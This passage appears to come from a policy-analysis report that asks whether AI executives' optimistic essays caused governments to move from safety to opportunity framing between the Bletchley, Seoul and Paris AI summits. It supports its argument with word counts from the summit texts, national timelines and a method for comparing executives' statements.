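# AI company leaders' abundance essays and the shift from safety to opportunity around the 2025 Paris summit

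## Background: the 2023 warnings, the later essays and the question of influence

In 2023 the heads of several leading artificial intelligence companies warned that the technology they were building might wipe out humanity. Over the next two years some of them, above all Sam Altman of OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT) and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), published essays about the wealth, cures and scientific knowledge they expected AI to bring. Governments also changed their language in this period. The United Kingdom hosted the first in a series of international AI summits in November 2023 and devoted it to safety. At the third, in Paris in February 2025, political leaders spoke mostly of investment, growth and keeping up with rivals.

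Company leaders and governments shifted their emphasis from safety to opportunity at nearly the same time, and the leaders' essays may have influenced governments. But both groups were also living through the same elections and commercial boom, so it takes care to tell whether the essays changed minds in government or whether the shift there would have happened anyway.

### The warnings of 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023, two weeks after Altman testified about AI to the US Senate. The one-sentence statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories.

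Four heads of AI developers who matter to the later story signed: Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI. Mark Zuckerberg did not sign, and the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that no leaders from Meta had. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, noted that Elon Musk had not signed, although two co-founders of his AI company, xAI, are on the Center's list. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, is not among the hundreds of names the Center displays, but James Manyika, one of his senior vice-presidents, is. So at most four of these seven men fit the story of company heads who warned of extinction and then turned to prosperity.

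The one-sentence statement committed its signatories to nothing specific. Meyer suspected that the lack of detail appealed to them, since the statement made the technology sound powerful and ruled out nothing its makers might want to do later. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said it was short because people object to small details and a longer text can bury its main point. He hoped that policies would follow. The lack of commitments makes the statement a weak baseline for judging whether the signatories later changed their minds, because a chief executive could sign it in 2023 and publish an essay on the end of disease in 2024 without contradicting himself.

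The statement is easy to confuse with an open letter from two months earlier, which asked for much more. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits, and legal liability for harm. By early May the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, had collected 27,565 signatures.

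Musk signed the pause letter. Altman did not, according to the institute, as *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing ‘risks to society’* (Narayan, Hu and colleagues) reported, and he later complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Pichai would not commit to a pause either, according to *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023). Altman signed the sentence about extinction, but Musk did not. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, signed both documents, so the two positions were compatible. Neither Altman nor Pichai had accepted a pause in 2023, so nobody can say that they abandoned one afterwards.

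### Abundance essays and frames

An abundance essay is a text by the head of an AI developer whose main subject is the prosperity, health or knowledge that advanced AI will bring. It may still discuss risks at length, just as a warning may promise benefits (the pause letter mentions the prospect of "a flourishing future with AI").

*The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024) is a clear example of an abundance essay, with shared prosperity as its theme. Altman's *Three Observations* (2025) and *The Gentle Singularity* are also abundance essays, as is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*.

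A frame is a way of presenting an issue that defines the problem, who or what causes it and what people should do about it. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, adds a moral judgement to that list and explains that framing works through selection and salience. A writer picks out some aspects of a subject and makes them easier to notice and remember, so readers overlook the others.

An AI system that can design new proteins could be discussed in terms of safety, opportunity or competition without anyone saying anything false. In the safety frame, the main concern is that somebody could use it to design a toxin. A developer who releases it untested is at fault, and governments should make testing compulsory. In the opportunity frame, the problem is that patients are still waiting for drugs the system could help to find. Slow regulators are to blame, and the remedy is quicker approval and more investment.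 In the competition frame, the main concern is which country has the best such system. The threat is a foreign rival, and the remedy is more data centres at home and perhaps fewer advanced chips sold abroad.

Such choices can change decisions. Entman recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain option. When they told other subjects that 400 people would die under that same option, support for it fell to 22 per cent.

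Kahneman and Tversky's experiment falls far short of showing that an essay can influence a government. Their subjects answered a hypothetical question on the spot and faced no opposing pressure from a party, budget or civil service. Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anybody, because what readers take in depends on ideas they already hold.

Two headlines about Altman's essays focused on superintelligence and job loss rather than prosperity. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, led with the forecast of superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people. The technology site BGR covered the second essay under the headline *Sam Altman on how life will change once AGI steals your job* (2025), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual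 work. Readers who learned of the essays through the news may therefore have come away with a different frame from the one Altman chose, though two headlines are weak evidence for this.

### The order of events

Between January 2023 and September 2026 the summits and the leaders' main texts came in this order:

| Date | Who | Summit or text |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2023 | Demis Hassabis | Interview with *Time* |
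| February 2023 | Sam Altman | *Planning for AGI and beyond* |
| 16 March 2023 | Sam Altman | Interview with ABC News |
| 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Pause letter |
| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman | Testimony to the US Senate |
| May 2023 | Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues | *Governance of superintelligence* |
| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Extinction statement |
| July 2023 | Dario Amodei | Testimony to the US Senate |
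| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea | AI Seoul Summit |
| 23 September 2024 | Sam Altman | *The Intelligence Age* |
| October 2024 | Dario Amodei | *Machines of Loving Grace* |
| 9 February 2025 | Sam Altman | *Three Observations* |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France | AI Action Summit, Paris |
| June 2025 | Sam Altman | *The Gentle Singularity* |
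| January to September 2026 | Dario Amodei | Essays of 2026, beginning with *The Adolescence of Technology* |
| February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi |

*The Intelligence Age* appeared almost sixteen months after the extinction statement, and two of the summits took place in between. *Three Observations* was the essay published closest to a summit. The software developer Simon Willison was already quoting it on his blog on 9 February 2025 (Willison, 2025), and the Paris summit opened the next morning. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The essay could have influenced the speeches in Paris but hardly the agenda, because the programme of such a meeting isn't drawn up over the weekend before it starts. Any case for a deeper influence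 has to rest on the two essays from the autumn of 2024 or on what the leaders had been telling governments in private.

### Three claims and one question

Three claims about the influence of AI company leaders need separate evidence. The first is that the leaders frightened governments in 2023, the second is that they reassured them in 2024, and the third is that governments then followed their lead.

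The first claim is that the company leaders changed their tone. This could be true of Altman but not Amodei, or of a leader's essays but not his other public statements. Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* four months before the Paris summit and then, according to CSIS, called it a "missed opportunity".

The second claim is that governments changed what they said about AI. Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden three weeks before the Paris summit and had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, so some of the change in the US message came from the change of administration. A comparison between governments has to allow for this, unlike a comparison between two texts by Altman.

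The third claim, that the leaders' change caused the governments' change, does not follow from the other two. *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), Mark Scott's analysis for DFRLab, a research unit of the Atlantic Council, describes the turn from safety to competition and links it to new leadership in Washington and Brussels and to other countries' appetite for growth. It does not mention the essays. Scott published this short piece on the summit's last day, so the omission proves little, but his account of the shift is coherent without them.

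The question is whether the move in elite discourse from the safety frame to the opportunity and competition frames, between late 2023 and mid-2025, would have been appreciably smaller or later if the heads of AI developers had published no abundance essays. Elite discourse is what governments, company leaders, senior advisers and the press that serves them say in public about AI policy. The essays are therefore a small part of the shift themselves, and it would be circular to count them as proof of their own influence. The test has to be what other people said, especially governments. Whether Altman and Amodei were right about the future is a separate question, because a mistaken forecast can be very influential.

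### Four possible answers

If the answer is yes, the essays were a *driver*. Official language should then shift after September 2024, first or furthest among officials who had encountered the essays' arguments. There should also be *uptake*, meaning documented use of an essay's wording, argument or proposal by someone who makes or advises on policy. Some shared wording is stronger evidence of influence than other wording. A minister who expected superintelligence in "a few thousand days" would almost certainly have taken the phrase from Altman, directly or through the newspapers, but a promise of growth would not be evidence of his influence, because ministers made that promise long before chatbots existed.

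The opposing answer, *reflection*, is that the essays followed a change already under way and added little to it. On this view, officials were talking about opportunity before the autumn of 2024, and the pace of change stayed much the same after the essays appeared. Any borrowed phrases should have appeared first in government strategies and industry lobbying, and later in the essays.

Another possibility, the *common cause* hypothesis, is that company leaders and governments had little influence on each other and both responded to the same outside pressures. An election, a rival's technical success or a surge in investment could have discouraged both chief executives and presidents from talking about danger. If so, the essays and official speeches should shift from safety to opportunity at about the same time, soon after an event that affected both groups, and make similar arguments in different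 words. Governments that felt the same pressures but ignored the essays should also have shifted.

Last, the essays may have been an *amplifier*, strengthening a shift that had already begun or making it more respectable. In that case, official language would have started to change early, as under reflection, and then changed faster or become more confident once the essays were in circulation. Some people would have cited the essays, but mostly those who already leaned that way and wanted an authority to cite. For example, a minister who wanted to talk less about extinction could cite a company leader who had signed the extinction statement.

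More than one of these hypotheses can be true. The driver and reflection hypotheses can't both hold for one government over the same period, but outside pressures could have turned both groups while the essays amplified the result. The answer may also differ between Washington, Paris and London. Amplifier and driver differ only in degree. If the essays strengthened the shift enough, it would have been appreciably smaller without them, which is all the driver hypothesis requires.

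Timing and wording can also mislead. Entman locates frames in culture as well as in writers, texts and readers, and defines culture as the stock of frames that people in a group commonly use. Two speakers who draw on that stock will sound alike even if neither has read the other, so a resemblance between an essay and a speech is weak evidence of influence unless the shared phrase is rare. A lack of borrowed phrases does not rule out influence either, because chief executives meet ministers, and an argument can reach a government in conversation months before its author publishes it. The company leaders would then have influenced the government, but not through their essays.

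## How far official language changed, and when

The driver, reflection, common-cause and amplifier hypotheses predict different timings, so the first step is to compare how governments talked about AI before and after Altman published *The Intelligence Age* in September 2024. The international AI summits are convenient for this comparison because each of the first three produced a short text that governments negotiated line by line and endorsed publicly.

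### The Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration largely about the dangers of AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" but focuses on "frontier" AI, mainly general-purpose models that match or exceed the best then in existence. The governments saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models, whether deliberate or accidental, and were particularly worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

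In the Bletchley Declaration (2023), governments undertook to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, adopt risk-based policies at home and support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. They also gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for testing their own systems. None of this was binding, and the declaration also commends a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, likewise spoke of both safety and opportunity. In his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he talked of seizing the opportunities of "the greatest breakthrough of our own time" while keeping people safe. Officials were therefore already using the language of opportunity when their emphasis on safety was at its strongest.

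On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a shorter text, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), published by the UK government. It describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". The leaders promised to support AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test advanced models, and to build networks between them. They also called for bridging digital divides and for environmentally sustainable technology. An annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), covered only safety research. The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

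The Paris statement of February 2025 has different priorities. The text that the Prime Minister of Canada published lists six: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without concentrated markets, good effects on work, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. Nine founding members set up a platform and incubator for "public interest AI", which would pay for shared data, computing power and tools that no single company owns. The signatories also agreed on a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs, and welcomed another on its energy use. On safety, they praised the two earlier summits, took note of the voluntary commitments from them, and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". They did not mention weapons, loss of control or catastrophe.

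The Canadian list of signatories has 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Other totals circulate because the lists differ. The version that the French president's press office issued on the day, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists Estonia twice, omits Cambodia, and includes organisations such as UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face. The United States and the United Kingdom are not on any of the lists.

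### What the word counts show

Counts of six words give a rough measure of the change. "Safety", "risk" and "catastrophic" represent the safety frame, and "innovation", "growth" and "opportunity" represent the opportunity frame. The counts include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based" but exclude titles and lists of signatories. Since the texts differ in length, the figures in brackets give the rate per 1,000 words. For example, "safety" occurs 12 times in the 1,135 words of the Bletchley Declaration, a rate of 10.6.

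| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 1,135 | 682 | 796 |
| safety | 12 (10.6) | 8 (11.7) | 4 (5.0) |
| risk | 18 (15.9) | 4 (5.9) | 1 (1.3) |
| catastrophic | 1 (0.9) | 0 | 0 |
| *Safety words together* | 31 (27.3) | 12 (17.6) | 5 (6.3) |
| innovation | 2 (1.8) | 3 (4.4) | 3 (3.8) |
| growth | 2 (1.8) | 0 | 1 (1.3) |
| opportunity | 3 (2.6) | 2 (2.9) | 1 (1.3) |
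| *Opportunity words together* | 7 (6.2) | 5 (7.3) | 5 (6.3) |

Governments' joint texts used opportunity words about as often in Paris as at Bletchley (6.3 per 1,000 words, up from 6.2), but their use of safety words fell by more than three-quarters. Some of the space went to other subjects, with "sustainable" appearing six times in the Paris statement and three times in the longer Bletchley Declaration.

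This fits poorly with a simple version of the driver hypothesis. If Altman and Amodei had taught governments to talk about abundance, the opportunity words should have become more common. The essays could still have had an effect by making danger seem less pressing, but that would not explain why the safety words began to decline before the essays appeared. Nearly half of the fall in those words (9.7 of 21.0 points) had already happened by Seoul, four months before *The Intelligence Age*. This early fall came almost entirely from the word "risk", while "safety" was slightly more frequent in Seoul than at Bletchley.

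The counts are small enough that one more "risk" in the Paris statement would have raised its rate by 1.3 points. They also don't show how each word is used. Two of the four uses of "safety" in the Paris statement refer to the previous summits, and one of the two uses of "opportunities" in the Seoul statement is in the title of a United Nations resolution. The word list also leaves out "safe", "innovative" and "benefits". "Frontier" may be a more telling word, because it marks the specific concern that brought governments to Bletchley. It occurs eight times in the Bletchley statement, twice in the Seoul statement and never in the Paris statement.

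A bigger difficulty is that the British, the South Koreans and the French each had their own reasons for hosting a summit, so the texts differ partly because the hosts did. Eight countries and the EU endorsed all three. Canada, Germany and Japan, for instance, accepted both the 2023 text, which warned of catastrophe, and the 2025 text, which did not. They may have changed their minds, but they may equally have been willing to accept whatever a friendly host proposed, since none of the texts committed them to much.

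### The French turn of early 2024

Official language in France had begun to change before the Seoul summit. In March 2024 the government-appointed French Artificial Intelligence Commission published its report, *AI*. The first chapter is titled "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it", and the commissioners wrote in their summary that "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity". They worried about France falling behind. American investment in AI was 20 times French investment, they wrote, and between 2001 and 2022 wealth per head had grown by 29 per cent in the United States but only 14 per cent in France. They argued that France therefore had to master the technology or "risk losing control of our future".

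They proposed public investment of €5 billion a year for five years and expected a large return. They estimated that automation could double France's annual growth rate for a time and add between €250 billion and €420 billion to national output after ten years. They thought AI might also speed up innovation, for example by finding new proteins and materials, which could raise growth permanently. This official document combined the opportunity and competition frames six months before *The Intelligence Age* and seven months before *Machines of Loving Grace*.

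However, the commissioners still wanted to constrain companies, through a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. This goes well beyond anything in the Bletchley Declaration. They also proposed an international fund for public interest AI with €500 million a year. The platform that the Paris signatories launched eleven months later seems to build on that proposal, and the leaders' promises of cures and cheap intelligence include nothing similar.

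Anne Bouverot, an engineer who co-chaired the commission, became President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy and the organiser of the Paris summit. The meeting had its name by 21 May 2024, when the Seoul Declaration referred to "the upcoming AI Action Summit". Bouverot explained the name in July on the Washington AI Network Podcast (2024), whose host was still calling the event a safety summit. According to Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action*, she said that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so to hold people back. In the podcast's notice of the interview, *Anne Bouverot, President Macron's Special Envoy for AI, calls for action* (2024), she asks for action beyond "commitments". Axios carried the same message a day later under the headline *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024).

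The shift was visible to an outside observer by 24 July 2024, when Pouget (2024) wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, that France had "deprioritized" the frontier risks discussed at Bletchley in favour of openness and innovation. He noted that South Korea had also dropped "safety" from the name of its summit. According to Pouget, the French suspected that talk of extreme risk served American companies, because rules to address it would keep challengers out. The commission had described an American requirement that computing providers report foreigners training powerful models as an attempt to slow down foreign AI and reinforce American domination. France had also nearly blocked the EU's AI Act while trying to weaken its rules for powerful models.

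Pouget's July 2024 description fits the February 2025 statement well, and he wrote it two months before the first essay, so the essays cannot have started France's shift from safety to opportunity. They might have made Macron's officials more confident over the autumn, but there was little left in the agenda for the essays to change.

*Three Observations* was published on 9 February 2025, too late to influence even the wording of the summit statement. The EU's member states had voted on endorsing the statement several days before the summit opened, and the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the vote closed on the evening of 6 February with every delegation in favour.

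Private lobbying of French officials in 2023 could still have played a part, but the essays would have followed it.

### Vance's speech and the two refusals

The American change came later and was much more abrupt. On 11 February, three weeks into his term as vice-president, JD Vance told the leaders in Paris that he had not come to discuss AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He continued, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity" (Vance 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He said such conferences were usually too risk-averse, and that restricting AI now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". The *Spectator*'s transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, leads with his remark that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

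Vance promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that the administration would avoid excessive regulation, that AI would stay free of "ideological bias", and that it would create jobs for American workers. The first promise belongs to the competition frame. He said that the United States led the world in AI, that his administration meant to keep it that way, and that the most powerful systems would run on chips designed and made in America. He attacked two European laws, the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and urged Europeans to be optimistic about AI.

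Two passages count against the idea that he was passing on the company leaders' message. He argued that restrictions would unfairly benefit incumbents, a group that by 2025 included OpenAI. And although he may have shared the leaders' optimism about growth, he complained that "too many of the leaders in the AI industry" missed the point when they spoke of AI replacing workers, which he said it would never do.

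*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, said the speech had "reset the global dialogue". That is fair as a description of American policy, since the previous administration had strongly supported Bletchley. But the summit's change of subject predated the speech. The French had planned it for most of a year, and the EU had voted on the text five days before Vance spoke.

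The United States then declined to sign, and Reuters reported that it gave no immediate reason. According to CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral institutions and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The US government wanted to talk about opportunity, and the statement it rejected already contained very little about risk. It seems to have objected to the passages on fairness and sustainability, which the French had used to replace the earlier material on frontier risks.

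Britain refused on nearly opposite grounds. A spokesperson said that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Taken at face value, the objection is that the text was too weak on danger. That is a little odd, because a footnote in the French version confines the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", and Britain hosted the first of them. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to tell what in the text the government disagreed with.

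Many people suspected that Britain was simply following the United States. Downing Street denied it, noting that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* accepts that the refusal looked like an about-turn for a Labour government that had planned to regulate AI, but looks for its causes in domestic policy. Both explanations could be true, since a government already inclined towards growth would have found it easy to please a new American president. The public statements do not show which mattered more.

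### New names in London and Washington

British policy had begun to change the previous summer. In July 2024, within weeks of taking office, the Labour government asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit for Sunak, to draw up an *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. The plan had that title from the start, two months before Altman's essay. The government published it on 13 January 2025, with 50 recommendations on subjects including data centres, public data and the use of AI in public services, and adopted it as the basis of a strategy for growth. The autumn essays could have influenced its contents, but they did not prompt the commission.

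Days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce also dropped "safety", renaming its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Names are easy to change and ministers choose them to send a signal, so they are good evidence about elite discourse but poor evidence about the staff's daily work. The British institute kept working on the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons and for cyber attacks, much the same dangers that the Bletchley signatories had singled out. "Security" also moved the subject closer to defence and policing, and further from bias or harm to consumers. The new British name therefore narrowed the safety frame more than it abandoned it. The American name went further, since "innovation" comes from the opportunity frame.

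Judging by the names and the refusals, the governments shifted from safety to opportunity at different times. France had shifted by March 2024. Britain began in July 2024, after a change of government, and the result showed in January and February 2025. The US government shifted between January and June 2025, after an election. Only the US shift wholly followed or coincided with the first three essays, and it also has the most obvious rival explanation, the election.

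### Safety work that continued

The shift from safety to opportunity was less complete than the speeches suggest. A week before the Paris summit, a team led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, published the first *International AI Safety Report*. More than a hundred people contributed to this survey of what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. Governments had promised at Bletchley in 2023 to build a common scientific picture of the risks, and the main result of that promise appeared just when leaders had stopped talking about them. The *AI Action Summit report* from AI for Good, a United Nations programme, found Bengio's survey somewhat "out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules".

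Company commitments followed a similar course. At Seoul, sixteen developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit setting out how they would identify severe risks in their models and at what point they would hold a model back. Many did so, CSIS found, but none presented its framework at the summit, where they showed new products instead. The firms' published policies became more detailed between 2024 and 2025, even though their speeches alone would give the impression that they had lost interest in safety.

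The French organisers also kept safety on the agenda. One of their five working groups dealt with "trusted AI", and the group's section of the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes safety and security as central to trust. Macron talked a lot about investment, but in Paris he also defended regulation, saying, "We need these rules for AI to move forward." China responded to calls for a Chinese safety institute by announcing a body of its own. Some of the roughly one hundred side events that CSIS counted were about loss of human control.

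Macron announced more than €109 billion of investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told delegates that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs". In a CSIS briefing, Caroli noted that when Macron described a European model for AI, he spoke of intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children, but left out the safety and fundamental rights on which the EU had built its policy since 2020. Officials arguably changed what they emphasised much more than what their agencies were doing.

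### A retreat or a wider agenda

People who had welcomed Bletchley mostly saw Paris as a retreat. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, urged countries not to sign a statement it considered vague and unambitious, and Amodei was also critical. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* describes the summit as a missed chance to advance global governance that became "a showcase of national technological ambitions". The critics' best argument is that governments expressed less concern in February 2025 than in November 2023, even though frontier models had become far more capable and the reasons for concern had grown.

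Others thought the agenda had been too narrow. As Pouget had observed, many countries worried most about missing out on AI, and a summit about the misuse of a few American models offered them little. The British had capped attendance at 100 people. The French said they had consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations, and reported that respondents did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI services. Jobs, energy use and access to computing power concern far more governments than the alignment of frontier models does. Fifty-eight countries signed in Paris, compared with 28 at Bletchley, which is some evidence for this, although a vaguer text is also easier to sign.

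The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* describes the change as a move from "a safety-only approach to a safety-and-growth approach" and presents it as an opportunity for Europe. The summit texts do not fully support this description. Bletchley was never only about safety, and the Paris statement mentions growth once. The description fits Seoul better, where leaders paired safety with innovation and gave both some substance.

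Defenders of the wider agenda can reasonably answer the charge that Paris was frivolous by saying that job losses and the concentration of AI in a few companies are also risks. The French commission had argued in 2024 that such risks deserved more attention than hypothetical extinction. The defenders' case for dropping the frontier risks is weaker, because the leaders at Seoul had covered safety institutes as well as digital divides and the environment in 682 words.

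## How to measure a change of tone in executives' texts

Governments began to talk less about risk before the abundance essays appeared. Whether and when company leaders changed their own tone is a separate question. The usual evidence is a frightening quotation from 2023 paired with a cheerful one from 2024 or 2025. Such pairs are easy to find but often prove little, because the two texts differ in many other ways.

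### Why a warning and an essay compare badly

The extinction statement is 22 words long and has no room for benefits, while a personal essay may run to thousands of words on any subject the author chooses. Somebody whose opinions had not changed would therefore look far more optimistic in the essay. Testimony to a legislature differs from both because the legislators choose the subject and the questions, and the witness knows they are considering new laws.

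Altman's remarks in early 2023 show that an executive's tone can depend on the setting. Wright (2023), in *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution*, quotes him telling the Senate in May that AI could "improve nearly every aspect of our lives" but could also "go quite wrong". At a conference in January, he had described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". He probably chose his words more carefully in front of senators. Treating the two remarks as a trend would instead suggest that he had become less worried by May, the month in which he signed the extinction statement.

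The analyst's choice of quotations and starting year can also mislead. Someone who already believes in the shift will tend to pick the most alarming sentence from 2023 and the most optimistic from 2025. The year 2023 is an awkward starting point because the press had just become more anxious about AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) studied 5,846 articles published by 18 popular news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and found that the share with language about danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Executives interviewed in spring 2023 were answering more worried questions than they had a year earlier, so some later cheerfulness may just be a return to normal.

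### Five questions for every text

The remedy is to match like with like: testimony with testimony, essay with essay, speech with speech. It also helps to put the same questions to every text:

1. Which harm does the author name?
2. How severe does the author say it could be?
3. What does the author ask governments to do?
4. Which rival, if any, does the author name?
5. How much of the text concerns risk?

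The first two questions distinguish a warning about faked videos from a warning about extinction, which a simple count of the word "risk" would treat as the same. The third is probably the most informative, because a licensing law could be expensive for a company, unlike a change of adjective. The fourth identifies texts that frame AI as a competition. The fifth keeps a text from getting full credit for a single dutiful paragraph.

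Sundar Pichai of Google is a good subject for a trial because he has addressed the same topic for years. His article *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI* (2020) appeared in the *Financial Times*. Five years later he spoke at the Paris summit, and Google published the text as *The AI Action Summit* (2025). The last row of the table counts every passage about AI's harms or ways of controlling them, including Google's own principles. The figures are approximate.

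| | Op-ed, January 2020 | Paris speech, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Deepfakes, abuse of facial recognition | Inaccurate answers, deepfakes, effects on jobs, energy use, unequal access |
| Severity | "Real concerns", nothing catastrophic | "Complexities", and a reminder that fears about new technology rarely come true |
| Request to governments | Regulate AI, with new rules for areas such as self-driving cars | Rely on existing laws and fill gaps, avoid holding back innovation, invest in infrastructure, skills and adoption |
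| Rival | None | None, though he mentions European competitiveness |
| Share on risk | About 70 per cent of 750 words | Under 10 per cent of 2,400 words |

Pichai named more harms in 2025 than in 2020, and he didn't predict catastrophe in either year. But the space he gave to risk changed, as did what he wanted from governments. In 2020 he cited the GDPR, the European privacy law, as a strong foundation for regulating AI. In Paris in 2025 he warned against "entirely new laws" and against different rules in different countries.

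But one text is an op-ed and the other is a speech at a summit whose hosts wanted investment. The speech Pichai gave in Brussels the day after the op-ed's date is a fairer match for the Paris speech. Inquirer's *Google CEO calls for regulation of artificial intelligence* (2020) reported that he said there, too, that AI needed regulation and could have "negative consequences". The change in what he asked of governments therefore still appears when two speeches are compared. He also continued to call for regulation after 2020. In May 2023 he wrote another op-ed for the same newspaper, and Business Insider's *Google's CEO Sundar Pichai says AI is 'too important not to regulate'* (2023) reported that he again wanted AI regulated, and regulated well. In the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google CEO*, he played down the race between companies and said that the race to build AI responsibly mattered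 more.

So Pichai's request to governments changed between May 2023 and February 2025, but his optimism is much older. Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’*, pointed out that Pichai had been ranking AI above fire and electricity for years. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) took his best-known line from Paris, "The biggest risk could be missing out", as a sign of the summit's new mood. But he had written a similar line just over five years earlier, when he ended the 2020 op-ed by saying that AI could improve billions of lives and that "the biggest risk may be failing to do so". Comparing only these slogans would therefore miss the change in his request to governments.

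In Paris, Sundar Pichai spoke of a "once-in-a-generation opportunity", a phrase he had used at the United Nations in September 2024. The opening of the UN speech, which Google published as *UN Summit of the Future*, already presents AI entirely as an opportunity. Sam Altman published *The Intelligence Age* that same month, so there is little reason to think Pichai learned the tone from him.

### A score for techno-optimism

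Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, tried to quantify executives' tone. The doctrine is an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to complicated social problems. It is narrower than the opportunity frame, since a person can expect AI to cure diseases without thinking that technology is better than every other remedy.

He began with 19 powerful people: the chief executives and chief technology officers of the leading generative AI companies and of the chipmaker Nvidia, the managing partners of large venture capital firms with stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic, and two prominent individuals, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. In March 2025 he searched for book chapters, op-eds and blog posts of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017, and found 32. He left out speeches and interviews unless they were published as blog posts or op-eds, so he included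 Pichai's Paris speech but not Altman's Senate testimony. The extinction statement was too short to include. Musk and Demis Hassabis had written nothing that qualified.

Pérez-Urbina then ranked the authors by how many words they had written and on how many dates, and kept the top seven. Altman, Amodei, Pichai and Mustafa Suleyman run or have run AI companies or divisions. Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja are investors. Pérez-Urbina chose two texts by each, 14 in all. Where he had a choice, he preferred two different types, such as an op-ed and a blog post. This gives a broader picture of each author but is the opposite of comparing texts of the same type.

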